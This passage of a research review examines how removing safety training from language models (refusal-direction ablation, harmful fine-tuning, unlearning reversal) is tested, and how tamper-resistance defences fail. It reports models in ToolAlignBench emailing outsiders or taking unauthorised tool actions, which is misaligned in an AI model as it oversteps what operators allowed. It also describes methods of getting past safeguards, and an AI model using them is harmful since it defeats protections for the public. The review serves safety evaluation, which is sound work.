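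Hadetskyi and colleagues measured this effect while trying to remove only the refusals that concern cybersecurity. Their employer, the security company Cracken AI, wanted a model for authorised attack tests. They computed the refusal direction from cybersecurity prompts alone. Their most successful case was Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters. The table gives its refusal rates before and after the edit, on the team's own test prompts and on a set they compiled from public benchmarks.

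| Subject | Team's own prompts | Public prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 100% → 7% | 88% → 51% |
| Misinformation | 100% → 88% | 98% → 74% |
| Privacy violation | 100% → 44% | – |
| Illegal goods | 100% → 56% | – |
| Violence | 100% → 75% | – |
| Explicit content | 100% → 100% | – |
| Chemical and biological | – | 100% → 88% |
| Harassment | – | 88% → 74% |
| Illegal activities | – | 91% → 85% |
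| Copyright | – | 50% → 40% |

The altered model almost never refused the team's own cybersecurity prompts, but it still refused the public ones about half of the time. Hadetskyi and colleagues noticed that it complied less the more a request differed from the prompts used to make the edit. A tester who saw only the public results might conclude that half of the cybersecurity refusals had nothing to do with safety training, when the edit had probably just failed to remove them.

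Testers can reduce the problem by taking their test prompts from a different source than the prompts used to make the edit. They can also make a second variant with a different list of prompts. If a behaviour disappears from both variants, the choice of list is less likely to be the cause.

### One refusal mechanism or several

The uneven results for Kimi K2 do not settle whether refusal is one mechanism or several. They are evidence against a single mechanism that handles every subject equally, since an edit based on cybersecurity would then have reduced refusals about violence and explicit content by a similar amount. But a single mechanism could still produce uneven results if it rated some subjects as more dangerous than others. For example, a model might give each request a danger score and refuse when the score is above 5. If requests for misinformation score 6 and requests about violence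 score 9, an edit that lowers every score by 2 makes the model answer requests for misinformation but still refuse those about violence.

The averages for all 24 models fit this simpler account. Although the edit was derived from cybersecurity prompts, refusals of misinformation fell the most, by 22.3 points, compared with 15.5 for cybercrime. The results for Kimi K2 fit it less well. The original model refused only half of the copyright requests, which suggests a weak refusal that any edit should remove easily. But those refusals fell by 10 points, while cybercrime refusals fell by 37.

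Hadetskyi and colleagues also computed a separate refusal direction for each subject in five other models. The directions for illegal goods and violence were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.94, while the cybersecurity direction was less similar to the others, at 0.56 to 0.70. Joad and colleagues likewise found that different kinds of refusal partly overlap. These results suggest a shared mechanism with some parts that respond to particular subjects.

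This evidence is thin. Kimi K2 is the only one of the 24 models in which refusals clearly fell the most on the target subject. The team also counted refusals by searching for 31 phrase patterns, which can misjudge answers from de-aligned models. A better test would repeat the experiment with prompts about violence or misinformation. If refusal has separate parts, the subject where refusals fall the most should change with the prompts. The team's early attempts with general prompts removed refusals in every subject, which gives this idea some support, but the paper gives no figures.

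### Models that report wrongdoing

*ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) used matched pairs to study a behaviour that involves no refusal. The models' job was to read confidential company documents, summarise them and write an internal log. In 64 scenarios the documents contained evidence of wrongdoing, such as distributing expired medicines. Another 64 had the same format but described ordinary business. The models could also send emails and export, change or delete files. Each model went through every scenario five times, and software recorded whether it emailed an outsider, such as a regulator or journalist, or used a tool the job did not require.

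The researchers suspected that safety training makes models put public welfare ahead of an operator's instructions. If so, a de-aligned model should report less wrongdoing. The table compares four original models with their de-aligned versions. The paper gives reporting rates for all scenarios combined and for wrongdoing alone. The rates for safe documents can be calculated from those two because the safe and wrongdoing scenarios had the same number of runs.

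| Model | Outside contact, wrongdoing | Outside contact, safe | Any unauthorised action, wrongdoing | Any unauthorised action, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 43.4% → 6.9% | 9% → 3% | 57.8% → 30.9% | 29% → 26% |
| Mistral 24B | 27.5% → 0.3% | 1% → 0% | 84.1% → 65.3% | 11% → 18% |
| Llama 8B | 17.5% → 18.4% | 3% → 9% | 61.6% → 86.3% | 29% → 50% |
| Qwen Coder 32B | 7.2% → 5.0% | 5% → 1% | 52.5% → 64.1% | 42% → 17% |

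Keluskar and colleagues conclude that whistleblowing falls sharply after ablation in some model families, and that some, but not all, of the models' disobedience comes directly from safety training. The falls in Gemma and Mistral are far too large to be chance. Llama changed by only three runs out of 320 and Qwen by seven, so neither result is good evidence that ablation affects whistleblowing.

The paper describes all four altered models as ablated, but the Mistral and Llama versions are Dolphin models, whose makers remove refusals by fine-tuning. This fine-tuning could have taught Mistral to follow its operator more closely, which would also stop it from contacting outsiders. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with its safety training intact, contacted outsiders in only 0.3% of all runs, which Keluskar and colleagues attribute to training that ranks the operator's instructions above anything in the documents.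 A low rate of whistleblowing can therefore result from adding training as well as from removing it.

That leaves Gemma as the main evidence about ablation. Its results suggest that ablation did not broadly damage the model. If the edit had merely made the model worse at using tools, unauthorised actions should have fallen for safe documents too, but they barely changed. The edited Gemma took such actions almost as often on safe documents as on incriminating ones, so it seems to have lost most of its special reaction to wrongdoing. It also completed its logging task in 93.0% of runs, compared with 98.9% for the original.

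This still does not show that safety training created the reaction. The refusal direction may represent harm as well as refusal, and a model could learn to recognise harm in pretraining. Ablation might then have made Gemma less able to notice wrongdoing in the documents. The researchers could check this by asking the altered model whether each document contains evidence of wrongdoing. They could also read the reasoning that every model was asked to write before acting, because they scored only the actions. If Gemma still recognised the wrongdoing but no longer acted on it, their explanation would be much stronger.

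The altered models also emailed people inside the company, such as compliance officers, less often. Across all scenarios, the share of runs with such an email fell from 51.7% to 23.4% for Gemma and from 35.3% to 10.3% for Mistral. The models raised fewer concerns with anyone, so the alteration affected more than their loyalty to the public over the employer.

The Qwen pair shows the side effects of ablation most clearly. After ablation, the model finished its assigned log in 74.8% of runs, down from 97.3%, and took far fewer unauthorised actions on safe documents. When an edit disrupts the basic task this much, it is difficult to attribute any other change to safety training. The study had no random-direction control, which would have been most useful for this pair.

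### The cost of safety training across languages

Yoon and colleagues used four ablated pairs to ask whether safety training makes answers less useful in some languages than in others. They define its cost in language L as

Cost(L) = P(a judge prefers the ablated model's answer | L)

and compare each language with English by subtracting Cost(English). The questions were harmless but sounded sensitive, such as how to "kill" a running computer program. They took 100 questions from each of three test sets, translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and had GPT-5-mini compare the two models' answers in both orders.

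The average cost outside English was 19.3 points higher than in English for Gemma 3 and 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5. The differences were smaller for Llama 3.3. Qwen3's cost was lower outside English, averaging 47.9% compared with 57.4% in English. Yoon and colleagues explain Qwen3's result by comparing how often the original and ablated versions gave unsafe answers. Qwen3's safety training prevented fewer unsafe answers outside English, so the lower cost there may only mean that the training had little effect.

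However, the word "cost" is misleading. A cost of 50% means that neither model gives better answers overall. When Yoon and colleagues rechecked three of their pairs, judges preferred the original, safety-trained model in 68% of comparisons in English, 64% in Chinese, 59% in Thai and 56% in Korean. Either safety training had improved the answers or ablation had damaged them. The results support a difference between languages but do not show that safety training made the answers worse.

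Damage from ablation could also explain part of the difference, if the edit harmed English answers to sensitive questions more than other answers. The check for uneven damage covered only ordinary tasks. The pair of models trained with and without safety examples came from the Qwen3 family, and its loss from safety training was again lower outside English (41.6% on average). The claim that speakers of other languages lose more rests largely on Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, which had no such pair.

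Refusals explain only part of the gap. On the hardest questions, the original model refused more often in the languages with a larger gap. On the other two sets, refusal rates differed very little between languages, so most of the gap came from questions that both models answered. When another model labelled the reasons for preferring one answer, it most often chose practical usefulness and breadth of coverage. If the labels are right, safety training can make answers less informative in ways that counting refusals would miss.

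Answer length could have misled the judge, because some judges favour longer answers and ablation can change how much a model writes. In Fafuła's share-price experiment, for example, both ablated models wrote longer comments on the weaknesses of their own predictions. Yoon and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on answers of similar length. The gap fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points in Gemma 3 and from 10.9 to 8.0 in Qwen2.5, so length accounts for less than half of it. The judge also agreed reasonably well with native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, with kappas of 0.63 to 0.66 on about 100 comparisons per language.

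### Softened details in court texts

Court work gives a more concrete example of models omitting information without refusing. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models to draft translations and summaries, and criminal rulings often contain graphic descriptions that a clerk needs in full. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* turned 100 severe passages from public rulings into 5,200 prompts in German, French, Italian and English. The team ran each prompt three times and had three language models judge whether each answer contained a refusal or an added warning.

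Counting only refusals would have missed much of the problem, because Google's Gemma 4 refused almost none of the translations but attached a warning to 26.5% of them. Meta's Llama 3.3 both refused translations and added warnings, so the team chose it for ablation.

| Behaviour in Llama 3.3 | Original | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the task | 6.8% | 0% |
| Adds a warning | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Softens or omits explicit details in summaries | 12.3% | 3.7% |

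The fall in softened or omitted details is the most interesting result and the least reliable. The figures come from a single judge, and the three judges agreed only weakly on this question when the team compared them on the original model's summaries (a multi-judge kappa of 0.40). A summary has to leave things out, so judges can reasonably disagree about whether a missing detail is censorship or ordinary shortening. The two models also wrote summaries of different lengths. The team therefore did not use softening as a main measure. It read some of the summaries and found the same pattern, so the effect is likely real, but the threefold reduction is only a rough estimate.

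About two-thirds of the warnings remained after the edit, but they could still come from safety training. The circularity problem applies here too, because the team tuned the edit on prompts that Llama refused, so the tuning did not target warnings. Results from changing the system prompt suggest that refusals and warnings are partly separate behaviours. A single sentence identifying the model as a court assistant halved the refusal rate, while a longer prompt that expressly permitted sensitive content mainly reduced warnings. Computing a direction from answers with and without warnings, then ablating it, would test more directly whether ablation can remove warnings.

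Language affected these behaviours too. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% into German. Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss also refused more often when the instruction was in the same language as the disturbing passage. A tester who compares an original model with its uncensored variant in only one language could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the effect of safety training.

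A model's response to the same prompt can also vary by chance. Across the five models, 18.9% of the combinations of model and prompt produced a refusal or a warning at least once in three runs, but only 6.0% did so in all three. If a tester runs each prompt once and a warning disappears after the edit, it might have disappeared without the edit. Averages over many prompts are therefore much more trustworthy than changes in individual answers.

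### Mapping coverage by type of harm

Safety training may cover some kinds of harm much better than others. To map its coverage, a tester runs both models on prompts for each kind of harm and calculates

coverage = compliance rate of the altered model − compliance rate of the original

The tester needs the altered model's refusal rate because that model may still refuse requests about some subjects. If both models refuse nearly all requests about a subject, their rates barely differ, and the tester can't tell whether safety training covers that subject until a better variant is available.

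A benchmark from Tech Against Terrorism (2026) shows how uneven safety training's coverage can be. Its pilot graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, including two that third parties had de-aligned. The organisation lists 152 ways terrorists could misuse AI and tested 26 of them. Each prompt allowed one answer, with no follow-up or attempt to get round a refusal.

The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. If a de-aligned variant complied with 95% of requests on every subject, coverage would be about 75 points for explosives and 28 points for avoiding detection. The organisation believes developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected. That is plausible, but developers may also have chosen to block advice on privacy and planning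 less strictly because it has many harmless uses.

The stated purpose of a request mattered about as much as its subject. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the purpose changed from causing harm to research and the technical content stayed the same. A map of what safety training covers is meaningful only if the prompts for every subject have the same mix of stated purposes. Otherwise, a subject whose prompts happen to mention research will look poorly covered.

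The refusal rate also depends on how testers count partial refusals. Full refusals made up 57% of all answers. In another 15%, the model warned about the danger but still gave the content. Counting those answers as refusals would raise the rate to 72% and make safety training appear to prevent much more than it did.

The two de-aligned models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The benchmark also tested the original models, so a tester could work out coverage for both pairs. The requests that the first de-aligned model did not comply with might all concern one subject.

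Some developers already test for this kind of misuse, but their categories are hard to compare. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, notes that OpenAI lists extremism as a test category for GPT-5.5 and that Anthropic used it as a red-teaming scenario for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Neither company defines the term in those documents. Anyone mapping coverage has to specify which requests belong to each category, or readers cannot tell whether a gap is in the safety training or in the test.

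### How many prompts are enough

Dividing a test into many categories leaves few prompts in each. The terrorism pilot collected about 92 answers per model, or three or four for each type of misuse. That is enough to compare the types when the answers from all 27 models are pooled, but far too few to compare them within a single model.

A result of zero refusals can be especially deceptive. If a model's true refusal rate is p, the chance of seeing no refusals in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest refusal rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

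p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 50 prompts, p is 5.8%, so a variant that answers all 50 may still refuse up to that share of similar requests. With 18 prompts, the limit rises to about 15%. A tester needs 59 prompts without a refusal to rule out a refusal rate above 5%, and 299 to rule out one above 1%.

These limits apply to one category at a time. If a tester uses 50 prompts in each of 26 categories and the variant's true refusal rate is 5.8% in every category, on average 1.3 categories will show no refusals by chance. To keep the chance of even one such error at 5%, the tester has to divide 0.05 by 26 in the formula, which doubles the limit for a category with no refusals to about 12%.

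The formula also assumes independent prompts, and repeated runs of the same prompt are not independent. If each prompt runs m times and the results for one prompt have a correlation of ρ, then

effective sample = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In the court study, stable differences between prompts and models explained about 73% of the variation in refusals and warnings. If ρ is 0.73, the 15,600 answers per model carry about as much information as 6,300 independent ones, or fewer if passages from similar cases produce similar results. With the same correlation, the 320 runs per model on wrongdoing in *ToolAlignBench* would be equivalent to roughly 80 independent ones, which would still be enough to make Gemma's fall in outside contact convincing.

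The same calculation works for compliance. After the cybersecurity edit, Kimi K2 still refused every harmful request for explicit content, but the test was too small to show that the edit had no effect on these refusals. The team's set had only 16 prompts on explicit content, and some prompts in the set were deliberately harmless. Even if all 16 were harmful, the altered model could comply with up to 17% of such requests and still have a reasonable chance of refusing every one in the test.

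## Testing whether a safeguard removes an ability or only hides it

A model that gives no useful answer about a dangerous subject may know the answer and refuse to give it, may have lost the knowledge in later training, or may never have had it. Developers can aim for any of these outcomes by training the model to refuse, training it to forget (unlearning), or filtering the subject out of the pretraining data. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because an attacker who finds an easy way to uncover a hidden ability can use it, but would have to rebuild a missing one.

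Multiple-choice questions can often identify a model that merely refuses, since it will usually still pick the right option. But if a model scores low, they can't show whether it has lost the knowledge or only stopped expressing it. Altering the model gives more information, and the table lists the results a tester should expect.

| What the tester does | Model that only refuses | Model that seems to have forgotten, with the knowledge still in its weights | Model that never learned the subject |
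|---|---|---|---|
| Ablates the refusal direction | It answers with the knowledge it had | Little changes | It complies, but its answers are wrong or vague |
| Fine-tunes on unrelated harmless text | It may stop refusing | The knowledge may return | It gains nothing |
| Fine-tunes on some facts about the subject and asks about others | It answers the others correctly | It answers many of the others correctly | It does little better than guessing on the others |
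| Puts the answer in the prompt | It can use the answer once refusals are gone | It may fail to use the answer | It can use the answer |

If unlearning has removed the knowledge, the model should respond to fine-tuning like one that never learned the subject. De-alignment should open a wide safety gap in a model that only refuses and almost none in a model that lacks the knowledge. Both predictions hold only if unlearning has not damaged the model in other ways.

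### Recovered knowledge and newly taught knowledge

Fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that unlearning has suppressed, as Che and colleagues showed by reversing unlearning within 16 training steps. But a model may also score higher after fine-tuning because of what it learned during the fine-tuning itself.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses a test to distinguish removing knowledge from hiding it. The tester takes a set of facts that are unrelated to each other and that unlearning should have removed, fine-tunes the model on some of them and asks about the rest. The fine-tuning should make the model try to answer, but its data contains none of the held-out facts. If the model now answers those questions correctly, the knowledge was probably still in its weights.

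One way to express the result is to compare the held-out accuracy after retraining, Aᵣ, with the accuracy before unlearning, A₀. If g is the score from guessing, then

recovered share = (Aᵣ − g) / (A₀ − g)

Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right, falls to 30% after unlearning, and rises to 70% on the held-out questions after retraining. Guessing would score 25%, so the recovered share is (70 − 25) / (80 − 25), or about 82%. Unlearning had therefore hidden most of the knowledge without removing it.

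The facts have to be independent, because a model that learns one fact about a virus may work out another. For one of their four datasets, Deeb and Roger used randomly generated names and birthdays, which are about as independent as facts can be. Their first version accidentally gave some names two different birthdays. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a forum post about the paper, reports that after they fixed this error, retraining no longer recovered the facts. Unlearning seems to have worked there, but the model had learned those facts through fine-tuning. On the other three datasets, which test knowledge from pretraining, unlearning still failed to remove the information. A developer who tests unlearning only on facts recently taught to a model may therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

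Fine-tuning on unrelated text is a simpler control because it cannot teach the missing facts. *Deep Ignorance* tested circuit breaking this way. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal activations when processing harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly made it ineffective, so circuit breaking had only hidden the models' knowledge of biology.

A tester can also give the same fine-tuning to a model that never learned the subject. Any improvement in that model must come from new knowledge or better test technique. Test technique can matter a lot. The *Deep Ignorance* team trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about biological threats, hoping to suppress their knowledge further, but the models' scores often rose. False documents should not teach correct answers, so the team suspects that this training made the models familiar enough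 with biology to exploit clues in the questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP biology test.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* studies a two-layer neural network whose stored knowledge researchers can inspect directly, so they can check whether unlearning removes knowledge without relying on the network's answers. However, a network that simple may not behave like a large language model.

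### Refusals that are harder to ablate

Ablation works well when refusals depend heavily on one direction, so training that spreads the signal more widely should make them harder to remove. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested this on six versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The versions came from Safety Pretraining, a project that introduces safety during pretraining instead of afterwards:

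- one learned from raw data;
- one learned only from text that classifiers had rated safe;
- one learned from safe text and from unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary text;
- one added labels that mark harmful material, called metatags, to the safe and rewritten text;
- one added examples of refusals to the safe and rewritten text instead;
- one combined all of these safety ingredients.

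The researchers also included the standard SmolLM2, GLM-4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3. They ablated all ten models, gave each original and ablated version the same 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 identify refusals.

The version with every ingredient still refused most harmful prompts after ablation and lost the fewest refusals of the six. Adding either metatags or refusals to the rewritten text also helped preserve refusals. The version with only safe and rewritten text refused the most harmful prompts before ablation but lost many of those refusals, so a high initial refusal rate did not predict how well refusals would withstand ablation. Harmless prompts drew few refusals before or after ablation.

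Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach. But none of the six versions had refusals as its only safety ingredient, so the evidence has to come from the ordinary chat models, which differ in many other ways. The results support combining ingredients more strongly than they support a conclusion about any single one.

The test also used only 50 harmful prompts, so a refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction. The paper gives no error bars, calling them "Too expensive", although anyone can calculate this margin from the counts. Each recipe also had only one trained model, so chance differences in training could have changed how the recipes ranked. The judging is more reassuring. Two people labelled 200 of the 2,000 answers and agreed on 195, and GPT-5's refusal counts correlated with theirs at about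 0.98.

The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost no refusals, probably more because of the edit than because of the model. Zhao and Dong removed every refusal they measured from a Qwen3 model of the same size by fine-tuning. As the paper describes it, the edit was an unusual form of ablation in which the researchers subtracted each group's average activations before looking for the direction of greatest variation. That subtraction removes the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, which Arditi and colleagues use as the refusal direction. The edit worked well on Llama 3.3, but if the description is accurate, it may have missed much of the refusal signal in other models.

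Counting refusals also cannot show whether filtering removed knowledge, because a model trained on safe text might comply but answer inaccurately.

### Longer, explained refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that ordinary refusals are easy to ablate because they are short and formulaic. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, they trained three small models to give a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then an ethical reason for it. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that each version refused.

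| Model | Ordinary refusals | Ordinary, after ablation | Extended refusals | Extended, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 96.7 |

The judge labelled answers as safe or unsafe, so it may have counted some incoherent answers as refusals. This can't explain most of the gain. After ablation, 89.1% of the extended-refusal Llama's answers were coherent, so even if every incoherent answer had counted as a refusal, its true refusal rate would still be about 82%.

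The defence also made ablation more damaging. The extended-refusal versions of Llama and the smaller Qwen lost about five points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when ablated, while the ordinary versions lost about one. An attacker would therefore have to accept a worse model. The extended training lowered scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points before any attack.

It is less clear why the defence worked. Abu Shairah and colleagues point out that ablation brought the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts closer together in ordinary models than in extended-refusal ones. But distance alone can't explain the result in Llama, where the extended-refusal model refused far more often even though its remaining distance was smaller (61, compared with 83 for the ordinary model). The main results also compare the extended-refusal models with the released chat models, not with models given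 the same amount of extra training on short refusals, so some of the improvement may come from additional refusal training of any kind.

### Models that never learned the subject

Filtering pretraining data aims to leave no dangerous knowledge for an attacker to uncover. *Deep Ignorance* pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. The strictest filter removed every document that a keyword search flagged as possibly about biological threats, which was about 8% of the pretraining data. A less strict version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last stage of training. This classifier added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

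The filtered models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. According to the paper, a few hundred steps or fewer can undo earlier tamper-resistant methods. Fine-tuning on relevant text is a much harsher test than de-alignment because it is meant to teach the model missing knowledge as well as uncover hidden knowledge. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't change the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, as expected if they had little hidden knowledge to recover.

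In one result that looked less favourable, an attack on the models' internal activations was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions. The attack did not work when the models had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives, so the researchers suspect that it helped the models exploit clues in the test.

Ten thousand training steps may still be affordable. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that they cost about $200. It also points out that nobody has rigorously studied how resistance changes with model size. If larger models need fewer steps to learn a missing subject, filtering might protect them less than it protects small ones.

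A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone else supplies. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well with the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them resist using it, which is a good reason to combine the two safeguards. But no model resisted fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. The researchers argue that a model with a search tool may add little danger, because a person could use the same tool directly. That argument is weaker when the hard part is understanding or applying the search results.

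The models had no formal instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how filtering interacts with the safety training of a finished chat model. The unfiltered model also scored only about 50% on the ordinary WMDP biology test. Filtering may be harder to get right for a model that can infer more from the remaining documents.

### Why surviving one method is not enough

Claims that safeguards are durable have failed before. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model so that its safeguards survive, and reported resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025, first posted December 2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined such claims and found that small changes to the test could reverse them. They warned against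 relying too heavily on these safeguards and advised researchers to limit their claims to precisely defined attacks that they had examined rigorously.

Switching to a different kind of attack can reveal a hidden ability just as well. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used ablation against two defences, TAR and SEAM, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability, but ablation needs no fine-tuning, so it never triggers that damage. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM, ablation raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0–2% to 73–96%, depending on the benchmark.

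TAR did better, with attack success rates of 26% on one benchmark and 62% on another. For the third, the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what it describes as the same search. All of these rates are higher than a single altered model would achieve, because Kuo and colleagues counted a success if any of 96 ablated versions answered the request. The best single version of the SEAM model, chosen using separate prompts, answered 58%, 84% and 8% of requests in the three benchmarks. SEAM clearly failed against ablation on two of them, but testing it with one poorly chosen edit could have made it look strong.

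An attacker needs only one method that works, so surviving one removal method does not show that a safeguard is durable. The most relevant result is the safeguard's worst one among attacks that leave the model useful. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is built around this idea. It tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama 3, against nine kinds of tampering. These covered harmful and harmless fine-tuning as well as an attack on internal activations.

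They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and how convincing they are. For each model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the configuration with the highest harm score cut one Qwen3 model's accuracy from 59% to 18%.

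At least one attack raised each model's harm score above 0.74. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with ideas from prompt attacks, averaged 0.84 and was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning scored 0.81 to 0.82, so the exact ranking matters less than that several methods worked. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened safeguards, though less severely. Models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were similarly vulnerable in preliminary tests.

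The defended models did little better. TAR lowered the worst harm score by 0.12, but the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Testing only against a weak attack can also make a defence look much more effective than it is. After the researchers tuned another defence, Booster, against a weak attack, it reduced that attack's harm score on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, every tuned defence still ended with a score of at least 0.82.

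Hossain and colleagues studied safeguards based on refusal, so their results are not evidence against filtering. Their nine attacks also leave out refusal ablation, which Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested in *INSEP*. They compared seven defences on eight models, using four attacks that edit the weights to remove refusals and one prompt attack, and checked whether the models still answered ordinary questions properly. One defence reduced the harm score to 0.003 on a small Llama model, but that model refused 86% of harmless requests. Another reduced it to 0.007 on a Gemma model, but that model gave a direct answer only 17% of the time. These damaged models would have ranked among the safest on harm score alone.

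The team's defence, also called INSEP, makes a model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart along the refusal direction, so an attacker can't easily estimate that direction. On a defended 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the most effective attack reached a harm score of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for the undefended model. The result is promising, but Brugere and colleagues designed both the defence and the benchmark, and they trained the defence against the type of prompt attack used in the test.

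Testers also have to work out a new attack for each defended model, as *Fool's Gold* (2026) stresses. A defence may move the refusal direction, and refusals may then survive only because the tester removed the direction found in the original model. Brugere and colleagues recalculated the direction, but they did not test an attacker who optimises it against the defended model. They also left out harmful fine-tuning, which defeated most of the defences in *TamperBench*.

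## What the results say about the deployed system

A test of a de-aligned model measures what that model can do, but most people will only use the original. How well the result applies to the original depends on who can change the weights. Anyone can alter an open-weight model. To get the same behavior from a closed model, an attacker has to steal the weights, change them through a fine-tuning service or find a way past the safeguards around the unaltered model.

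### Open-weight models

If the weights are public, the variant's score is direct evidence of what the release makes possible. It is only a lower bound, because an attacker may have more time, money or skill than the tester. A low score is reassuring only if the tester tried about as hard as a capable attacker would.

OpenAI attempted such a test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assumed an attacker with technical experts and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train this one much further. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology,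 with a web browser, and separately in hacking exercises. This training goes beyond de-alignment because it tries to add dangerous skill as well as uncover it.

On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the altered model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The altered model scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Under its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, so Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three.

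Removing refusals could not help in the hacking exercises, because the original model never refused them. Further training slightly raised scores on professional-level problems, but the gain was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. These results don't show that the ability was absent, since many failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better software around the model could raise its scores. They also estimate that it would solve 75% of the professional problems given 367 attempts at each. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching published code for weaknesses, but much less so for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

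A low score is good evidence of a missing ability only after the tester has ruled out remaining refusals, sandbagging, and damage from the method used to remove the safety training.

Wallace and colleagues also asked how much gpt-oss would add to the open-weight models already available. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. They did not fine-tune the competing models, so they probably underestimated those models' worst case and overestimated what gpt-oss would add, which makes their conclusion that the added risk was small more credible. However, they note that relying on such comparisons could allow a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, to reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

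OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. That conclusion may stop being true while people still have the model. OpenAI cannot recall downloaded copies or add safeguards to them, and an attacker in late 2026 can fine-tune the same weights with newer methods and help from much stronger models. A developer of an open-weight model therefore needs a margin of safety for attacks that nobody has invented yet, and OpenAI's comparison with o3 does not measure that margin.

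### Closed models that someone could steal or fine-tune

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without filters or monitoring and remove its safety training, as anyone can with an open-weight model. An uncensored variant's score shows how much the thief would gain but not how likely the theft is, so it is mainly useful for helping a developer decide how much to spend on protecting the weights. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company encrypted the stored copies of Astra and restricted access to them because of the model's hacking ability.

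Fine-tuning services are harder to judge because the customer can change the model's behaviour, but the provider still hosts the model and can screen the training examples and filter the answers. The customer normally cannot ablate a refusal direction, because that requires access to the activations or weights. A result from ablation is therefore weak evidence about what a customer could do. A better test would fine-tune the model through the service, with the provider's screening switched on.

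That screening may not be reliable. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which researchers easily got past it. It also reports that Google's cloud service at the time let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models on any data. For a service like that, a fine-tuned variant is nearly as informative as it would be for an open-weight model, apart from any filters that still apply to the answers.

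### Closed models behind a guarded service

Most leading models belong in this group. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight major releases from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI that month, and outsiders cannot download any of them.

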